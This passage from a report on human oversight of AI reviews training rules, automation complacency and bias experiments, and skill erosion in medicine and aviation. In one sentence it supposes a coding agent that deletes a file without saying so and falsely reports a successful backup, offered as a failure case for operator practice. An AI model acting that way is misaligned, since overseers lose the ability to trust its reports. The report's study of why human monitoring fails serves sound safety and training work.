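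JSP 936 is less definite about proof, as its training section does not specify what a trainee must demonstrate or how often. It is firmer on some related duties, such as requiring projects to involve users in testing, including after software updates and after engineers retrain the AI. If people and AI learn from each other's behaviour, someone must also provide assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case.

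Checks on operator training are mostly internal. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must give the ministry's leadership an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Results from edge-case exercises would support that statement well, though the policy does not explicitly require them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of these officers, still describes JSP 936 as the department's detailed policy on responsible AI. An assessor can also use the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 6* (2024), a general safety rule with its own assurance framework for competence and training.

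### What airline pilots have to prove

Europe is still preparing its aviation rules for AI. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA already asks organisations to adapt their training and licensing to the AI system. In late 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation.

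The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a general framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers human factors for AI that assists a person or works in a team with one. EASA lists aircrew, air traffic controllers and training organisations among those the rulemaking affects. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Until those rules are final, an assessor cannot know what a controller will have to prove before working with an AI assistant.

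Aviation already has a demanding standard for pilots. Under EU rules, airline pilots normally have to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, that includes emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. A pilot who fails has to retrain and pass before flying passengers again. None of the AI frameworks combines the three main features of this check: the result applies to a named person, it expires, and it depends on how that person handled emergencies.

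A simulator check is limited evidence of how a pilot would handle a real emergency. Pilots know that a check is coming and roughly what it will contain, while a real failure comes without warning. One check also contains few emergencies. If a pilot handles five out of five correctly, and the five are independent and equally difficult, the result is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% (at that rate, the chance of five successes is 0.55⁵, or about 5%). For an individual pilot, a check therefore mainly catches serious weaknesses. An airline with 1,000 pilots, each checked twice a year, would see 10,000 simulated emergencies a year, which is enough to estimate how its pilots perform as a group.

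Airlines can run these checks because many pilots fly the same type of aircraft and its main failures are well known. AI-enabled systems often lack both advantages. A hospital may be the only one in its region with a particular tool, and after an update, a simulator scenario based on what the tool missed last year might test the wrong skill.

The table compares the frameworks with the pilots' check.

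| Framework | Who needs training or competence | In what | Evidence | Who checks | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others operating AI for a company | AI literacy suited to the person and use | Measures taken | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Attendance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | Limits, anomalies, automation bias, overriding and stopping | No particular test | Provider before sale; national authorities in use | Competence, but not necessarily tested |
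| NIST, MAP 3.4 and 3.5 | Operators and practitioners | The system's performance and trustworthiness; oversight | Documented processes; tests suggested for generative AI | The organisation itself | Attendance, or tested competence if the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | People whose work affects AI performance | Whatever the organisation finds necessary | Records of competence; evaluation of training | Internal auditors, and outside auditors for certification | Competence, but not necessarily tested |
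| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon operators and commanders | Capabilities and limits in realistic conditions | Certification of training; tests of the weapon | Armed services and department reviewers | Attendance for the individual |
| DoDM 5000.101 | Users who take part in tests | Predicting the system and reacting to unexpected behaviour | Operational test data | Operational test agencies | Performance at failure, for a sample |
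| JSP 936 | Users and those who decide on use | Limits, calibrated trust, edge cases, fallback working | No particular test of trainees | Senior officers and executive boards | Practice with failure, but no set proof |
| EASA's AI proposal | To follow in rules for each area of aviation | Human factors | To follow | Aviation authorities | Not settled |
| Airline pilots' check | Each pilot | Normal flight and emergencies | A pass, normally every six months | Qualified examiners | Performance at failure, for each person |

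### How much the rules should prescribe

Most of these frameworks leave the content and amount of training to the organisation, with good reason. AI literacy rules cover both an estate agent who drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a nurse who relies on an AI monitor. A fixed course would waste the estate agent's time or leave the nurse unprepared. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that its own organisations develop and use AI too differently for one set of roles and responsibilities to fit them all.

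The other main argument is cost. The European Union justified the softer literacy duty partly by the burden that strict obligations would place on smaller companies, and argued that such obligations would not suit every provider and deployer. The burden is real, since a rule requiring a day of training and half a day of testing per employee each year would take 15 working days from a company of ten, which would also have to find someone able to write the test. A large company could spread the cost of writing the test over thousands of employees.

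One objection to flexible training rules is that companies tend to meet them with attendance records, which are the easiest evidence to collect. An attendance record looks the same whether the course was excellent or useless, and it does not change when an update gives the tool new weaknesses or when an operator forgets the material. If customers and regulators accept these records, a company that pays for realistic exercises spends more than a competitor that shows its staff a video, but gets no extra credit for it.

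These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a rule can leave the training flexible while being strict about the evidence. The hospital could choose how to teach its radiologists, as long as it showed that they find bleeds the tool has missed. The rule should be stricter where an error could cause more harm. Proof of attendance is enough for the estate agent, whose worst error is an embarrassing advertisement, but not for the nurse. Article 26(2) of the AI Act would be stronger if it required deployers to show how they had established an overseer's competence.

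Small organisations would not have to build every test themselves. The supplier of the bleed tool has scans from its own trials, including some on which the tool failed. It could turn some of these scans into a test for all its customers and replace them after each major update. Each hospital would only need to arrange the reading sessions and add some scans of missed bleeds from its own patients.

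## Automation complacency and automation bias

The hospital with the bleed-detection tool expects its radiologists to catch what the tool misses, even after months in which it has nearly always been right. Automation complacency can lead them to check less because the tool usually works, as when a radiologist skims the scans it has not flagged. Automation bias can lead them to give the tool's output more weight than the evidence warrants, as when a radiologist studies a scan, notices a doubtful shadow and dismisses it because the tool raised no flag.

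### Overreliance and justified trust

A radiologist can know exactly how reliable a tool is and still be complacent, by checking too little for what is at stake. The hospital's tool misses 50 of the 500 bleeds in 10,000 scans. If it also raises 450 false flags, it leaves 9,100 scans unflagged, of which 50 show a bleed. A radiologist who believes that an unflagged scan is clear will be right about 99.5% of the time, so that belief is justified. Skipping the scan is still a bad idea, because reading it takes minutes and a missed bleed can kill.

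People can also rely on a system too little. The abstract of *Humans and Automation* calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful system "disuse", and names false alarms as a common cause of disuse. An assessor who looks only for excessive trust could overlook night staff who no longer open flagged scans first because most of the flags are wrong.

Researchers sort the resulting errors by what the system did. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the tool fails to detect a thin bleed and the radiologist reads the scan as normal. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the tool might mark an old calcium deposit as fresh bleeding, leading a doctor to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient even though the patient's scan from last year shows the same bright spot.

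The doctor may have made that commission error without opening last year's scan, or may have opened it and believed the tool anyway. The second case is purely a mistake in weighing evidence, but the first also involves too little checking, so complacency and bias overlap in practice. An assessor needs to know which happened, because displaying the old scan automatically would help a doctor who never looked at it but might do nothing for one who looked and discounted it.

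### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty participants flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The software caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the software had missed.

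*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail, for a 24-person experiment with the same design. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. Participants whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the missed malfunctions after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

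Among participants whose software had constant reliability, the level of that reliability made no significant difference. The software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of the group and only 9 for the other half, and both halves were about equally poor at spotting the rest. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply watch bad systems more closely than good ones. The researchers had predicted that constant reliability would matter because they thought people form a fixed view of a device early on and each similar encounter confirms it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a mediocre tool will keep its users alert.

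In the 1993 experiments, though, the effect disappeared when people's only task was watching the gauges. They then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. So the finding applies to operators who have other tasks, including most radiologists and nearly everyone who supervises a coding agent.

### Decisions with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes its design and results in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulation, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

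| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | None given | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, because it helped them with the other 88 events.

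The aid's overall benefit depends on how harmful the errors were. With the aid, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events and about 6 fewer on the remaining 12. If an error on one of those 12 had been 1.8 times as harmful as an error on any other event, the aid would have had no net benefit. An assessor who sees only that people score higher with a tool cannot tell whether more harmful errors have cancelled out the gain.

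The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Telling operators a system's real error rate may therefore do little to make them more vigilant, and here it would have raised their opinion of the aid. Students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, but this may only be because those who caught the bad instructions knew about them.

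The participants were students earning course credit in a session of little more than an hour, and their errors put no lives at risk. The aid was wrong on 12% of events, a higher error rate than that of many products people use at work. The experiment shows that an aid can cause errors that people would not make alone, but hospitals could not apply its error rates to their own staff.

### What happens to attention

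*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links automation complacency and automation bias, attributing both largely to how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, operators favour the manual tasks, because neglecting those has visible consequences. The automated task usually runs without intervention, so each uneventful hour gives the operator another reason to look elsewhere. Bias can arise in a similar way, when an operator looks at the right display but gives it too little attention to take in what it shows.

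This explains why complacency disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch, and why Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Expertise helps a person interpret a scan, but it does not give them more attention to divide, and an expert has usually seen the system work many more times. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its most senior radiologist is exempt from either problem.

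In Skitka's experiment, students who had the aid did not steer significantly better or worse than those without it, and they found the session just as hard. This fits poorly with the idea that the aid freed attention for other work, which should have improved their steering. Perhaps the measure was too coarse to pick up a small improvement. Or the students may have stopped looking for events without using the spare attention for anything, which is closer to handing over responsibility. In line with this, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors.

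In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared the monitoring, and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction also had no effect, while a briefing on both types of error reduced only commission errors. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment does not rule out that a second person with no other task would help. But it is evidence against counting two busy people at one screen as two independent checks.

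### Bainbridge's ironies

Well before these experiments, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the problem lies in the work automation leaves to people. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants such as chemical works. She observed that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

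Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The better the automatic system, the less often anyone needs to intervene.
2. People who rarely intervene get little practice, and their skill and knowledge of the process fade.
3. People who rarely see anything go wrong stop watching closely.
4. When they do have to take over, something unusual is probably happening, so they need more skill than normal.

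The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later discussion of her paper, expands on the point about skill, explaining that people who can't do a task themselves don't know what to look for when monitoring it.

Bainbridge based the claim about watching on laboratory studies of vigilance, which had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, also conclude from decades of evidence that vigilance declines quickly and reliably, and that motivation often fails to prevent it. Most people therefore can't follow an instruction to "stay alert" for a whole shift.

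Bainbridge found problems with most of the obvious remedies. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers could make the system fail more often to keep operators alert, but operators would then stop trusting it. She was more positive about designing systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control.

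Bainbridge also identified a problem that closer attention would not solve. If a computer uses more information than a person and decides faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule it. She called this an impossible task. An engineer supervising a coding agent is in much the same position when the agent writes code much faster than anyone can read it.

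*Ironies of Automation* is an argument rather than an experiment, and how strongly it applies depends on the process being automated. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended that the system shut itself down, which removes the need for skilled intervention by an operator. A coding agent can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its pilots have to stay able to fly it. An assessor should therefore find out early whether the system can stop safely, because much less depends on the operator if it can.

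### When it makes sense to check rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers had measured complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide their time, and it is sensible to look only rarely at something that almost never goes wrong. Someone who does this will miss some failures even with perfect judgement, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

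Suppose the coding agent makes one harmful change in 5,000, each harmful change takes four hours to repair, and checking a change takes two minutes. A check that always catches the harm saves an average of 240 ÷ 5,000 minutes, or about three seconds, so an engineer who skips most of these checks is using their time well. But if, at the same error rate, a harmful change could destroy the customer database and take 2,000 hours to repair, the same check saves an average of 24 minutes, and skipping it is reckless.

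The objection has some force against the gauge experiments. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught only about a third of them. The 1992 team had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they still had to catch whatever the software missed. But participants whose software varied in reliability had the same instructions and caught far more malfunctions, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in steering between the groups. It is therefore hard to call the poorer watching efficient.

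*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this type and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy, which supports the claim that they monitored badly. But their strategy became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

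The practical lesson from Moray and Inagaki is that assessors should set a standard for checking before judging anyone against it. The safety case should state how often the operator is supposed to check, how long each check takes and why that rate is enough. If the operator has little reason to check that often, a reminder is unlikely to sustain the rate. Each check takes two minutes of the engineer's own time, while customers bear most of the loss if the database disappears. Making the check quicker, or having software hold the few changes that could do serious damage, reduces this conflict.

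### A label for the result

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that "complacency" renames the event it is supposed to explain. An investigator may conclude that an operator missed a warning because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the warning. The explanation can't be disproved, and it doesn't show what to change.

Official sources do not always define complacency in a way that investigators can apply. NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents, quoted in the 1992 report, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Investigators can rarely observe self-satisfaction, and the assumption tends to look unjustified only after something has gone wrong. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, mentions a widely used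 accident classification that lists complacency without defining it.

The same article describes a near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in 2015, when a team of track workers walked back to their work site without first having trains stopped. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency had played a part. But they had walked the same way earlier that day, also with trains running, and nothing had happened. A manager can learn more about how the team judged the risk from that earlier walk than from the word "complacency".

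The criticism that complacency is a circular explanation is weaker against the best experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues varied the software's reliability first and measured detection afterwards, so the results could have contradicted their explanation. They established that steady reliability and competing tasks make people miss more failures, but not that anyone was self-satisfied. An assessor can use this finding without assuming anything about the operator's state of mind, by asking how steady the system's performance is and what else the operator has to do. If a safety case lists "operator complacency" as a hazard and "awareness training" as the measure against it, the assessor should ask which working conditions are likely to make operators miss failures, and what the developer has done about those conditions.

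### Current AI systems

The founding experiments used software that monitored a few gauges, but the same problems now occur with AI that writes text and code and recommends decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias, which it treats as a risk to people's autonomy. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It also cites two academics at Wharton business school who coined the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own.

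These findings come from very different tasks, so no single rate of automation bias applies to AI in general. The tasks differ partly in what the operator can check the output against. Skitka's students could glance at gauges that were always right. Programmers can often check code with a test suite that runs in seconds. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a 200-page contract can check the summary only against the contract itself, and reading it would take the time the summary was meant to save. The same person might reasonably be expected to catch errors in the code but not in the summary.

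Operators may also miss errors that appear where they don't expect them. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they can excel at difficult tasks and fail at some that seem simpler. People often decide what to double-check by how hard it looks. This works tolerably well with a junior colleague, but an operator reviewing a jagged system's work may study the difficult parts, find them correct, and approve without checking the easy part that contains the mistake.

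Interface design can also help, but the evidence doesn't support every plausible design. According to *Humans and Automation*, monitoring depends partly on how noticeable a system's status indicators are. The green "OK" light in the gauge experiments was a bad indicator because it stayed on when the software had missed a fault. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect. A display that shows the operator new evidence, such as last year's scan beside today's, is probably a better safeguard than one that only repeats the instruction to be careful. If these reminders also require a click, operators may start to approve them automatically.

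Reviewing more output also makes careful checking harder. The Financial Times column cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, where a surge in productivity from generative AI came with cognitive fatigue and weaker decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict this, since every extra output competes for the same attention. If a company plans for its reviewers to approve twice as much code after it introduces an agent, the assessor should not assume that each review will be as good as before.

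Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework, that the conditions for effective human oversight are not yet understood. They distinguish three levels of success. An overseer may take over when the AI fails, detect its individual errors, or rely on it so selectively that the two together do better than either alone. Skitka's students barely reached the third level. With an aid that was right on 88% of events, they responded correctly to 88.67%, although students without the aid responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events it got wrong.

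In one example, a tool that detects bleeding on head scans, Gaube and colleagues do not leave oversight to the radiologist reading the scan. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance. Neither has to stay alert through a long list of normal scans, so an audit can reveal that the department keeps missing thin bleeds even when no individual radiologist has noticed. But the audit may come weeks later, too late for the first patients whose bleeds were missed.

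## What training changes and what it leaves unchanged

A hospital whose audit finds missed thin bleeds will probably respond with a course, because a course is quicker to arrange than a change to the tool. How much it helps depends on what the course contains. Training for people who supervise automated systems comes in four main kinds:

- information about the system's limits, such as which bleeds the tool tends to miss
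- warnings about bias, which explain how people come to rely on such tools too much
- practice with planted failures, in which an instructor makes the system go wrong on purpose
- recurrent practice without the system, which keeps up the skill of doing the task by hand.

Researchers have studied the first three in experiments, most of them small and short. The evidence on the fourth comes mainly from observational studies of doctors and pilots.

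### Information about limits

AI literacy courses are a common way to tell operators what a system gets wrong. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases. For each case, they could use their usual references and, if they chose, look at a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

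Half the doctors received the chatbot's own recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors scored 84.9% on average with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1% in the group with the flawed set.

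Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average loss understates the effect on those cases. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that around 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors probably never saw the bad advice, and those who did would have lost even more.

It is tempting to conclude that the course did nothing, but the trial can't show that, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the aim as measuring automation bias among physicians, which doesn't require an untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points compare bad advice with good advice, not with none. What it does establish is that doctors remained susceptible after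 20 hours of teaching that included critical evaluation. A hospital therefore can't offer such a course as proof that its staff will catch a chatbot's mistakes. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test cues in the interface.)

Trained doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, compared doctors who used a language model and their usual references with doctors who used only the references. All 58 who finished had received AI training. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Those doctors evidently failed to obtain some of its good suggestions or rejected them. The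 trial's abstract concludes that AI education is critical, but the trial doesn't support this, because both groups had the education and only one had the model. Training that taught doctors only to distrust the model might have reduced its benefit.

Telling good advice from bad is the harder skill. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so the ratings did not show whether its influence had helped. As in the doctors' trials, every participant received the teaching, so these results do not show what effect it had.

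Information can also fail to prevent an error at a later point, when the operator is looking straight at the danger. The Volvo experiment mentioned in the Financial Times column was part of the research in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which studied 106 drivers on a test track, in cars with highly reliable automation that still needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions had covered the system's limits and the driver's responsibility to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object.

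Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, perhaps because the car had dealt with everything else for half an hour. More training in watching the road would not have helped them, because they were already watching it. The result calls for some caution, since drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them hit anything, which few would assume on a motorway. The 28% crash rate was also measured after drivers had received instructions, which may have prevented other crashes.

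None of these studies tested mistakes caused by not knowing a fact, such as a new doctor's belief that the absence of a flag rules out a bleed. Information should reduce these mistakes more than any other kind.

### Warnings about bias

Some courses teach operators about their own tendency to rely on automation. Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs also compared three versions of the training. In the ordinary version, students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. In the second, they learned that they must check every instruction. In the third, they learned that they must check every instruction, that people over-rely on decision aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both.

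| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of both errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation had a statistically significant effect. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. It had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment.

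A likely reason for the difference is that a commission error starts with a message on the screen, which can remind the operator of the warning. No message precedes an omission error, so the operator has to keep looking without a prompt, which is the part of the job that people do worst. Skitka did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that operators pay less attention to an automated task when other work competes for it.

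*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a bleaker conclusion, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. Students who understood the problem made fewer commission errors, but most people in the experiment still made some. They also flew the simulation straight after the briefing, when they were most likely to remember it.

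Expertise in the underlying task gives some protection too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience cut the loss from about 60 percentage points to 37, but very experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

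This experience was in reading mammograms, not in seeing the product fail. Operators of a reliable system may work for months without seeing it fail, so an instructor has to show them examples of failures.

### Practice with planted failures

The best evidence for a specific training method comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a laboratory study in Berlin. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand, then returned on another day to learn to use the aid. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, it worked perfectly for half the students but missed two faults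 out of ten for the rest. The experimenter gave this second group feedback on their own fault detection after each 20-minute block.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% (two of 11) among those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. The groups were very small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

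The students who had practised with misses also requested more information while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. Their rate did not decline significantly over the first nine faults. So the practice changed how they generally monitored the system, as well as whether they caught one fault.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the practised group failed to respond, so the practised group's earlier advantage had gone. The warned students had apparently learned as much from a single miss in use as the others had from the planted ones. Planted failures are therefore most valuable when the first real failure would do serious harm, or when operators would not learn of it. Both conditions apply to the radiologists, since the first missed bleed may kill a patient and the radiologist who missed it may not hear about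 it for weeks.

The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, the planted failures were wrong diagnoses instead of misses. Participants who experienced these failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but did not check more while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

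This is sensible behaviour, because a tool can be poor at one thing and good at another, but it means that an instructor has to include every important type of failure in the practice set, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. For the bleed tool, the set needs thin bleeds that the tool missed and old calcium deposits that it marked as fresh blood. For the coding agent, it needs a case where the agent deletes a file without mentioning it and another where it reports a successful backup when there is none.

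Even a complete set would leave some commission errors. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to refute it. They still drew the wrong conclusion, so they needed ordinary technical training to understand the life-support system better.

The instructor also has to choose how often the system fails during training. In the earlier hospital example, 50 of 9,100 unflagged scans contain a bleed, or one in 182. At that rate, a trainee would have to read unflagged scans for days to see a few misses, so a usable course needs a much higher rate of misses than real work. Radiologists might then expect misses as often as in the course and stop looking when none turn up, or distrust the tool so much that they ignore its correct flags. Telling them the real rate, and why the course exaggerates it, should reduce both problems, though none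 of these experiments tested this.

The Berlin students also had no time to forget what they had practised, because they took the test on the same day and it lasted less than two hours. An operator who completes such a course in January may see no failures until June, and the effect of the training may have worn off by then.

### Does using AI erode skill?

Everything so far assumes that operators can do the task themselves. Bainbridge predicted that they would lose this ability as automation took over the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first clinical evidence. The study followed 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. Once introduced, the AI was on some days and off others.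 The researchers compared the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

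On days with the AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. An evaluator who compared only those days with the days without it would credit the AI with a gain of about three percentage points, although the doctors' detection rate had been higher before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

There are several objections to reading the fall as damage done by AI:

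- Nobody randomised the doctors to exposure. The researchers compared two periods, and other things changed between them.
- The workload rose sharply. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully.
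- The patients differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association with AI.
- The largest falls occurred at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. If luck had helped those centres in the first period, their rates would have fallen anyway.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy also stayed about the same, so the effect on patients may be smaller than the headline rate suggests.

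A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. AI helped the less experienced group while they used it, but after adjustment their final rate was no different from their first, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could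 have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any harm may therefore disappear after people stop using the tool. The Polish study supports this, since the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and did many more colonoscopies overall, so they had plenty of unaided practice. After decades of experience, they are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the AI did cause the fall, a change in attention or effort is a better explanation than a loss of ability.

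Refresher training restores an ability that has faded, but it may do little for doctors who can still find adenomas and have become used to AI help. If a hospital switches its AI tool off one day a week to keep its radiologists in practice, they could read images less accurately on those days without having forgotten anything.

### Recurrent practice without the system

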